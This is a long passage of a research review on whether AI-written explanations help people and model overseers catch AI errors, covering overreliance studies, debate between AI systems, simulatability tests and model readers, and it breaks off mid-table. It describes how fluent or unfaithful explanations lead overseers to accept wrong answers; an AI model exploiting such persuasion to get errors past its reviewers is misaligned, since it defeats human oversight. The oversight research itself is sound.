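The explanations raise the pharmacist's accuracy from 76 to 78 percent, but the pharmacist catches half as many errors. Judged by accuracy alone, the explanations would look mildly helpful, even though the pharmacist could score 80 percent by accepting every answer and catching no errors.

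Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong AI answers. To show whether explanations help an overseer, a study has to report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The gap between these rates indicates how well people can tell the two apart. Here the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of right answers, the explanations in this example have the following effect:

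change in accuracy = 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) percentage points

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the explanations raise the pharmacist's accuracy by 2 points. At 75% they make no difference, and at 50% they lower it by 10 points, although the pharmacist responds to them in the same way in each case. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong about half the time, so their overall accuracy figures don't apply directly to a system that is usually right.

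### Early evidence that explanations increase agreement

Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied people who classified texts and answered questions with an AI's help. In some conditions, the AI highlighted words to explain its recommendation. According to *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), these explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

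Si and colleagues gave a similar warning about language models in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites their work and a study by Schmitt and colleagues (2024) as evidence that explanations from language models can lead to overreliance. But Schmitt and colleagues also found that laypeople with explanations could spot untrustworthy news articles as accurately as professional journalists.

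Sieker and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a system's weaknesses. They removed the colour from images before giving them to AI systems that answer questions about pictures. The 160 participants saw the images in full colour with the systems' answers, and half also saw explanations. One system answered that a photograph showed autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it had received no information about colour.

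The researchers chose images that the systems got wrong without colour. People who saw explanations for these wrong answers still rated the systems as more competent, by about 0.3 to 0.45 points on a 5-point scale. They even rated the systems higher on the ability to recognize colours. The ratings stayed low, at around 2 out of 5, because participants could see from the picture that the answer was wrong, whereas an overseer often has no such picture.

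### What an explanation adds to a wrong answer

People may follow a wrong answer even without an explanation, so a fair test of explanations needs a group that sees only the answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) includes such a group. In the study, 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines were on a scale from 1 to 5, and could revise their ratings after an AI labelled each headline true or false. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an old model. The researchers deliberately made some of the labels and explanations wrong.

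In the researchers' statistical model, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A misleading explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the total shift in both cases.

Explanations with faulty logic were less persuasive, so people weren't accepting explanations indiscriminately. However, the experiment found no evidence that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were less susceptible to misleading explanations. The researchers had selected relevant and coherent explanations to see how persuasive misleading text could be at its best, so a model's ordinary mistakes may be less convincing.

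Misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations had less to change.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, found a similar influence in a task with no objectively right answer. They asked 124 people to label short news extracts as left, centre or right. Each person labelled three extracts, saw GPT-4o's label and explanation for each, and could then change their own label. The researchers compared the labels with the website AllSides' rating of each publisher's political leaning.

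The share of people's labels that matched this reference rose from 68 to 76 percent when the AI's label matched it, and fell from 26 to 18 percent when the AI's label didn't. The AI matched the reference about half the time, so the two changes cancelled out and the overall figure stayed at 47 percent. People's confidence rose by almost the same amount in both cases, about 0.45 points on a 7-point scale.

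Everyone saw the AI's label and explanation together, so it is hard to say how much the explanation contributed. But longer explanations had more influence. People changed 37 of 186 labels after reading a three-point explanation and 14 of 186 after reading a single sentence. The model produced the two versions separately and sometimes labeled the same extract differently, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded those extracts.

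Someone who switches away from the reference label isn't necessarily wrong, since a left-leaning publisher can print a neutral article. Two trained researchers labelled the extracts themselves and matched the reference labels 90 and 82 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations influence people than that explanations mislead them.

### Explanations for people who can't check the answer

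*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared how several kinds of explanation affect people's judgment of AI answers when they have little chance of working out the answer themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, and the questions were difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

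The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an explanation that a different model had written afterwards to justify the answer. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
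|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces made people more willing to accept right answers and had no effect on their acceptance of wrong ones. Explanations in favour of an answer increased acceptance of both, but more for right answers (14 points) than for wrong ones (4 points). Palod and colleagues conclude that the traces and these explanations are persuasive but not informative, though their figures suggest a milder conclusion. Measured by the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, every kind of explanation helped people tell the two apart.

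Showing people arguments both for and against an answer reduced their acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 7 points. This is promising but weak evidence, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 points between groups of that size.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. Participants said 83 percent of the time that an explanation in favour of the AI's answer had helped them understand how the AI reached it, compared with 57 percent for reasoning traces. But the model that wrote the explanations in favour had not produced the answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the AI's answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly.

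These last figures don't come from a randomized comparison. A model may produce more confusing traces on problems it is less able to solve, and a reader could reasonably take the confusion as a warning. This would fit Nguyen's view that confusion can be useful. A tidy explanation written afterwards would remove the warning.

The effect also varied with what people already knew. Without any explanation, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people who said they couldn't solve the problem. The second group reached 57 to 59 percent with a trace, a summary or arguments on both sides, and 51 percent with an explanation that argued only for the AI's answer. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that explanations would matter most to people with no other way to judge an answer.

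### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether time and web access help people judge AI answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, earning $17.50 for each question. They made an initial guess, read a long answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right.

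GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions and the participants finished with 74 percent, so their research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Some participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers.

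Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A long answer makes this easy because most of its statements may be true even if its conclusion is false. For example, suppose an AI-written leaflet on diabetes makes ten claims and one of them is wrong. A nurse who checks five at random has a 50 percent chance of missing the error:

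chance of missing the error = 1 − 5/10 = 0.5

The nurse will probably trust the leaflet more after finding five true claims. That would be reasonable if the claims were unrelated, but it is a mistake if the treatment advice depends on the false one.

The experiment doesn't establish that confirmation bias was the cause. The questions were hard, and web research might also have misled people who had never seen GPT-4's answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73 percent, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. But this group was small, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

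For half of the 106 participants, GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up. Those participants averaged 73 percent, no better than the others. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so the result is weak evidence about what good guidance could do.

In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a language model about difficult questions did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that some participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy works well while people can answer questions the model can't, but it doesn't involve catching the model's mistakes, and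 it becomes less useful as models become able to answer more questions.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Whether people check an answer depends partly on how much effort it takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats the decision as weighing that effort against the benefit of checking. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do without them. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly.

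A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose an AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a reviewer loses $5 for each error that gets through. If checking always reveals an error, each check is worth:

0.2 × $5 = $1

For a reviewer whose time is worth $15 an hour, a ten-minute check of an AI answer costs $2.50. If the check is worth less than that, checking loses money. An explanation that cuts the check to two minutes lowers its cost to 50 cents, which could make it worthwhile. Some overreliance on AI may therefore be a deliberate choice to save effort.

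An explanation saves a reviewer time only if it contains something they can easily check. If the AI says that two drugs are dangerous together and quotes the line in the manufacturer's leaflet, a pharmacist can look it up in seconds. A fluent paragraph about liver enzymes might take longer to check than the answer itself. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability*, which Palod and colleagues cite, argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, because they seldom let the person verify the answer.

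In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true and a percentage for its certainty. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could click to open the two documents the AI had used.

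People most often named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. But those who saw explanations used the documents less, and turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. That is sensible if they can spot a bad explanation, but a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict gives them no reason to check the documents.

How easy the documents are to consult probably matters too. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which listing sources was associated with less overreliance, although people opened at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The researchers had checked that the sources were accurate and high-quality. Seeing good sources listed may therefore have reassured readers, and an impressive list of references might also reassure them about a false answer.

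Warren and colleagues' task also differed from ordinary fact-checking because participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers switched to this question after an early trial in which people asked to decide whether a claim was true mostly read the documents and ignored the AI. That trial suggests that people with good evidence in front of them may not need an explanation.

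### Answering before the AI does

Another approach makes people think about the question before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of restricting access to an AI's recommendations about healthy food. Danry and colleagues report that these restrictions significantly reduced overreliance, but people found them more demanding.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people coped best with an AI's wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least. Students likewise gave active physics classes low ratings even though the classes helped them. Designers who rely on user ratings might therefore reject the methods that work best.

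Bad explanations can still influence people who give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants in Danry's, Wang's and Recchia's experiments all did this, and the AI's answer still influenced them. They might have deferred even more if they had seen the AI's answer straight away, but those experiments didn't include a group that did.

### Arguments on both sides

A judge who hears only one side has to think of the objections alone. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. This is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an opponent is looking for their flaws.

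Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, who judged claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In others, a single copy argued for a side the researchers assigned at random. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly. Its second and third rows are calculated from the published results.

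| | Sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 448 | 61% | 60% |

The single adviser was highly persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Because it was wrong about half the time, its good and bad effects nearly cancelled out. A real AI system usually tries to give the right answer, which makes it a tougher rival for debate. If people responded to it in the same way, their accuracy with an adviser that was right 80 percent of the time would be:

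0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 37 = 75 percent

This is higher than the 70 percent for debate. But if judges in a debate are right 70 percent of the time whichever side the AI really favours, they would catch 14 of the 20 errors in a set of 100 answers with 20 wrong. People with a single adviser would catch about 7. Whether debate is preferable despite its lower accuracy depends on how much harm a missed error does.

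Recchia and colleagues found some support for this pattern in another experiment, in which 192 people discussed four difficult questions with GPT-3.5. The model answered three of them correctly. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers, and they moved less towards the model's answer. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), but the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse the model's wrong answers, so that result needs repeating. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a special method of oversight than with a modern AI adviser that chose its own answer.

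*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest experiments, in which 507 people read short debates between copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate about them.

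The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028). With a single adviser who was wrong half the time, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Random switching could explain part of the debate group's gain, because the group started below 50 percent and switching at random would have moved it closer to 50. Judging from the published percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the adviser group about 80, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference in their final scores.

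Combining people's judgments seemed to improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes in small groups by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy further. Judgments in which people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were correct 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent of all judgments. The results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges.

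Debate doesn't help in every setting. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that short debates did not help people with only limited access to a text answer questions about it. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so it suits oversight of an AI that knows more than its overseer. If the judge can easily read the same text, checking it directly may be simpler.

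### When fluent but empty text does harm

A fluent explanation with no useful information does harm if it makes people more willing to accept wrong answers. None of these experiments both tested deliberately uninformative explanations and measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers, but their results suggest when the risk is greatest.

People are most easily misled by an AI's explanation when they can't judge the answer for themselves. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who already knew the answer did well without an explanation, while those who couldn't solve the problem had little besides the explanation to rely on. Smooth writing is especially risky for them if the AI writes equally well when it is right or wrong. Danry's participants were less convinced by faulty logic, but only because they could see the flaw in the text.

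Warren's participants used the evidence less when they had an explanation, and some of Shao's students read an analogy and never returned to the textbook. An explanation that adds no information can therefore leave readers worse off if it leads them to skip a document that would have exposed an error in the AI's answer.

Finally, the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much its mistakes cost. The pharmacist at the start of this section missed 8 errors and wrongly rejected 16 right answers without explanations. With them, the pharmacist missed 14 errors and rejected 8 right answers. If a missed error costs five times as much as a needless rejection, the totals are:

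without explanations: 8 × 5 + 16 = 56

with explanations: 14 × 5 + 8 = 78

The explanations raised accuracy but made the overall result about 40 percent worse. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the totals would be 24 without explanations and 22 with them, a slight improvement. A pharmacy could test whether explanations help or hurt by adding answers with known errors to those its staff review and counting how many they catch with and without explanations.

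## Measures of explanation quality, and what they predict

Planting known errors and counting how many of them people catch is slow and expensive, so researchers usually judge explanations by cheaper measures. The table lists five kinds of measure, from the least to the most closely tied to what a reader can do, and shows how an explanation with no useful information could score well on each.

| Measure | What researchers compute | How an empty explanation could score well |
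|---|---|---|
| Text score | Similarity to a reference explanation, or a language model's marks for plausibility and coherence | It has the right words in well-formed sentences |
| Human rating | Average ratings of clarity, satisfaction or trust | It reads smoothly |
| Prediction test | How often readers correctly predict what the AI will do | It gives away the AI's answer |
| Decision accuracy | How often people decide correctly with the AI's help | It persuades people to accept every answer from an AI that is usually right |
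| Unassisted test | Scores on questions that people later answer alone | People learn from the practice that came with it, and no other group had the same practice |

### Scoring the text

BLEU, a common text score, counts the words and short phrases that an explanation shares with one written by a person. Suppose the person wrote, "The pancreas releases more insulin when blood glucose rises." Changing "more" to "less" reverses the meaning but keeps eight of the nine words. "High sugar levels make the gland secrete extra hormone" is a fair paraphrase, but the only word it shares with the original is "the". Newer scores convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They handle paraphrases better but can still rate contradictory sentences as similar.

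Similarity to a human reference is even less useful when the text is supposed to explain why an AI gave a particular answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that answers B when the right answer is A. The human reference gives reasons for A, so the model's explanation would score higher if it also argued for A, even though reasons for A can't explain why the model chose B.

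Researchers can evaluate an explanation without a reference by having people or another model rate it. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two ways of explaining why a program had labelled a product review as fake or genuine. People rated paragraphs from a language model higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. A high rating for decision support shows that people felt helped, but not that they could spot more fake reviews.

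### Predicting what the AI will do

Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the explained system will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it in two ways. In the forward test, people study some explained examples and then predict the system's output for new ones. In the counterfactual test, they see one input, the system's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of that input. In both tests, the score is an improvement:

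gain = correct predictions with the explanation − correct predictions without it

Suppose a chatbot states that white bread raises blood sugar quickly because it is low in fibre. A reader predicts the chatbot's answers to 10 similar questions about foods such as lentils and white rice. If the reader gets 7 right without the explanation and 8 with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. Most of the correct predictions came from what the reader already knew about food.

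Hase and Bansal tested five older kinds of explanation, such as lists of influential words, on 32 undergraduates. One program sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers balanced the examples between those the program got right and those it got wrong, so that students couldn't predict the program's answers well just by working out the correct ones.

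Only two improvements were statistically significant. A list of how much each detail had influenced the prediction raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data (p = 0.014), and showing a similar known case raised it by 10 points in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). The researchers made 20 such comparisons, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. Ratings did not seem to predict which explanations would help. Students gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several methods, but it raised accuracy by less than 1 point on the income data and by 4 points on the reviews.

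In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual test to explanations written by language models. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said the opposite.

Chen and colleagues calculated precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the model's answer matched what people inferred from its explanation. Precision was about 80 percent on yes/no questions about facts. Unlike the gain, precision doesn't subtract what people could have predicted without the explanation. In the white bread example, precision is also 80 percent if the explanation implies an answer to all ten questions, but the gain is only 10 points.

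People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision (0.01 to 0.02), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. The Casablanca explanation is plausible because its facts are true and its logic is sound, but it misleads readers about GPT-4. The comparison covered only four explanations per question, all from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the correlation might have been stronger if the explanations had varied more in quality.

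Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how well 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanations. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the explanations mainly made people more confident. Some people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a detail in the explanation. One reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

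### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can raise the score on a prediction test just by stating the answer. If a model must choose A, B or C and its explanation is "C fits best", anyone can predict that it chose C without learning how it chooses.

To limit this effect, Hase, Zhang and colleagues sort explanations by whether a reader could predict the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the question. They calculate the gain for each group and then average the two gains. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and produce a gain of 50 points, while the other 20 produce a gain of 5:

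ordinary average = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41 points

leakage-adjusted score = (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5 points

The adjustment reduces the effect of leaks but doesn't remove it, since an explanation that only states the answer still adds to the first group's gain. Excluding every leaking explanation would be too strict, because people naturally mention the conclusion they are explaining. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of human explanations in one collection leak the answer, and 97 percent in another.

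A simpler remedy is to test readers on a different question from the one explained, but the explanation can give away that answer too. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to other questions on the same passages. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. But in one published example, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office.

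The reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict what other models would answer. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers. So about three-quarters of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage, and the rest from information about how Llama 3 behaves.

Hong and Roth also tested whether fluent wording helps. They used software to find the sentence in each passage that most influenced a model's answer. Quoting this sentence in a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini turned evidence that the same software selected into a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. The rewriting may have removed details that GPT-5-mini needed.

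### Predicting an AI's decision and making one's own

Even a well-designed prediction test may not show which explanations help people make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI's decisions with making decisions, using photographs of food. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would decide that the food on a plate was more than a certain percentage fat. In another, people made that decision themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time.

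Each person saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI | People who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
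| Deciding for oneself | Trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding for oneself | People who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding for oneself | Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for oneself | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When they made their own decisions, they preferred the ingredient lists but were worse at overruling a wrong recommendation when they had them (p = 0.01). The prediction test did not show this difference, even on the plates where the AI's explanation was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

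They suggest that a prediction task makes people study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it. A third study offers some support. Eleven people thought aloud while making their own decisions, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. But the two main tasks also differed in other ways, particularly in that people predicting the AI's decision already knew how much fat was on the plate.

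Overall decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, but people caught errors better with one than with the other. Researchers who reported only overall accuracy would also have missed this difference.

### High marks for the text, no clear gain in accuracy

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested short explanations that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. In an earlier study, explanations by these two models had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for text quality. The same models also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgments in five experiments with no human participants.

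In every comparison below, the readers already had the program's data and a list of how much each item raised or lowered the forecast. The last two rows come from the same experiment.

| Task | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 42% | 39% |
| The same task, in an experiment that also tested mismatched explanations | 45% | 48% |
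| Predict how the forecast would change if the data changed | 53% | 58% |
| Judge the error in a new week after five examples, with or without explanations | 36% | 40% |
| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95% | 98% |
| Recognize an unreliable forecast | 30% | 15% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. Three of the four favoured the explanations, so a modest benefit remains possible.

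The drop in the last row is much clearer (p = 0.0003). The researchers produced unreliable forecasts by altering the household's past consumption figures, making them too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The explanations accurately described how the program had used these figures but presented them as sensible. Readers with an explanation were half as likely to notice a problem as readers without one.

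Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that explanations inflate confidence, but the explanations account for little of the increase. In the first experiment, average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 with the basic data and 3.81 with the list of influences and statistics about the program's accuracy added. Adding the explanation as well raised it only to 3.92, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.62).

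The second experiment gives better evidence of an effect on confidence, which rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with an explanation (p = 0.002) and to 3.90 with an explanation of a different week's forecast (p = 0.051). The two kinds of text did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), so the presence of text may have mattered more than its content, but the experiment can't establish this. In the other three experiments, explanations had little or no effect on confidence.

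The results might differ for people. A language model can easily read a list of numbers, so a paragraph that restates them adds little. A person who can't interpret the list might learn more from the paragraph, or might be more easily reassured by its fluency, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect.

### Model overseers that reject correct work

In another experiment with language models as readers, longer explanations made some models too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and the wrong ones failed exactly one. The researchers varied only the trace, which was an account of the steps the recommending assistant had supposedly taken, and the labels on the reviews. The most elaborate trace included a claim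 that the assistant had specifically verified the criterion in question.

The overseers caught at least 99 percent of the errors whichever trace they saw. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the overseers rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations with no trace and 60 percent with the most elaborate one. For one model, Qwen3-Next, the share rose from 58 to 96 percent. Two Claude Opus models showed only small increases, which could be due to chance.

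Many of the wrong rejections occurred because the overseers couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews cut the odds of rejecting correct work by about two-thirds, but elaborate traces still increased wrong rejections in the other three models. Counting only the errors caught would have revealed no problem with any of the traces.

This effect is the opposite of that in the electricity study, where an explanation made readers less suspicious. The evidence available to readers may explain the difference. The restaurant overseers always had a review that exposed the error, and their instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The electricity readers had to notice for themselves that the data were unusual for the season. Chen, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not settle whether a trace could hide a less visible error.

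### Whether a model can stand in for a human reader

Researchers use models as readers because models cost little to run and can make thousands of judgments. The results are directly useful for systems in which one AI checks another, but they are weaker evidence about people. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, reasoning traces made people accept more correct answers, whereas the model overseers in the restaurant task accepted fewer. The tasks differed, but the contrast shows that findings about model readers may not apply to people.

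Direct comparisons of models' judgments with people's give mixed results. Chen, Zhong and colleagues compared judgments of what a model's explanation implied about its other answers. GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49, and people's agreement with each other was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the first of Hong and Roth's studies, however, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time on yes/no questions, where random guesses would match about half the time.

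The instructions probably explain part of this difference. Participants in Chen, Zhong and colleagues' study had passed an exam and followed rules about what an explanation logically implied, while Hong and Roth's participants could guess however they liked. A model may be able to apply a strict rule as a trained person would but still be bad at imitating an ordinary reader.

Explanations also helped Hong and Roth's model readers far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 points on average for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, compared with 2 for people. The models could decline to predict, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

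Model readers may be more useful for choosing which explanations to test on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a simple program to do a reader's task using the information in an explanation. The program did relatively well with explanations that helped people and worse with explanations that didn't. If such a program can't do the task, the explanation may lack the necessary information. But people might overlook or misunderstand information that the program can use. A program trained on people's own decisions could be more realistic, but researchers would have to check it against new people.

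### Scoring analogies automatically

Automated scores for analogies have similar problems. *Teaching Through Analogies* tested 12 language models on a process with several separately scored stages. A model suggests a source to compare with a concept, matches their parts, and then explains the analogy.

For the first stage, the researchers counted a suggestion as correct if it was similar enough to a source in a collection of human-written analogies. The best models suggested at least one matching source in their first 20 attempts for about 75 percent of concepts. But an excellent analogy with an unusual source would count as a failure. The similarity threshold was also strict, because only about a third of comparisons between the human-written sources would have passed it.

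The second stage is closer to what matters in structure mapping theory. When the models received shuffled lists of the parts on both sides of an analogy, the best one matched every pair correctly in 78 percent of analogies, compared with 86 percent for people in an earlier study. Finding the parts of the source without a list was much harder, and even the best models produced parts close to those in the human-written analogies only 47 percent of the time.

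The score for the third stage was the explanation's similarity to one written by a person. It rose from 0.72 to as much as 0.85 when the models received the list of parts. Some of this increase was almost inevitable, because the human explanations describe the same parts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored analogies from 1 to 3. One set averaged 2.46 for coherence (whether the comparison made intuitive sense) but only 1.84 for the soundness of the mapping. An analogy can therefore seem sensible even when its parts don't correspond well, and so could mislead a student. The model's scores correlated only moderately with those of seven graduate students, from 0.34 for mapping to 0.51 for explanatory power. The students also disagreed with each other, though less about which analogies were better than about exact scores.

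*Boosting Scientific Concepts Understanding* (Yuan, Jiayang and colleagues, 2024) scored analogies by how much they helped a model, rather than a person, answer science questions. A "teacher" model wrote analogies for scientific concepts, and a "student" model used them to answer the questions. Free-form analogies helped the student models, and so did analogies the student models wrote themselves.

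This is a better test than similarity to a reference, but the concept may have appeared many times in a student model's training data. The analogy might then only help the model retrieve what it had already learned, whereas a pupil may be learning the concept for the first time. Shao and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later avoided this problem by testing analogies on pupils.

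### A protocol for measuring usefulness

To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to separate the effect of its content from the effect of having any text at all. They also have to test both learning and checking. An experiment with pharmacy students could do this in five steps:

1. Randomly assign the students to three groups. Everyone sees the same 40 AI answers on whether a patient can take two drugs together. One group sees only the answers, one also gets a real explanation of each answer, and one gets a placebic text of the same length, tone and amount of jargon.
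2. Include 10 wrong answers. For each of these, the real explanation is the model's own argument for the wrong answer.
3. Ask the students to rate the text and then accept or reject each answer. Afterwards, show every group the correct answers.
4. A week later, test the students on new pairs of drugs without AI. Include some pairs that require them to combine two ideas from the practice session.
5. Report how often students accepted right answers and wrong answers separately, along with the later test scores.

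These invented results show why both comparison groups are necessary.

| | Answer only | Placebic text | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
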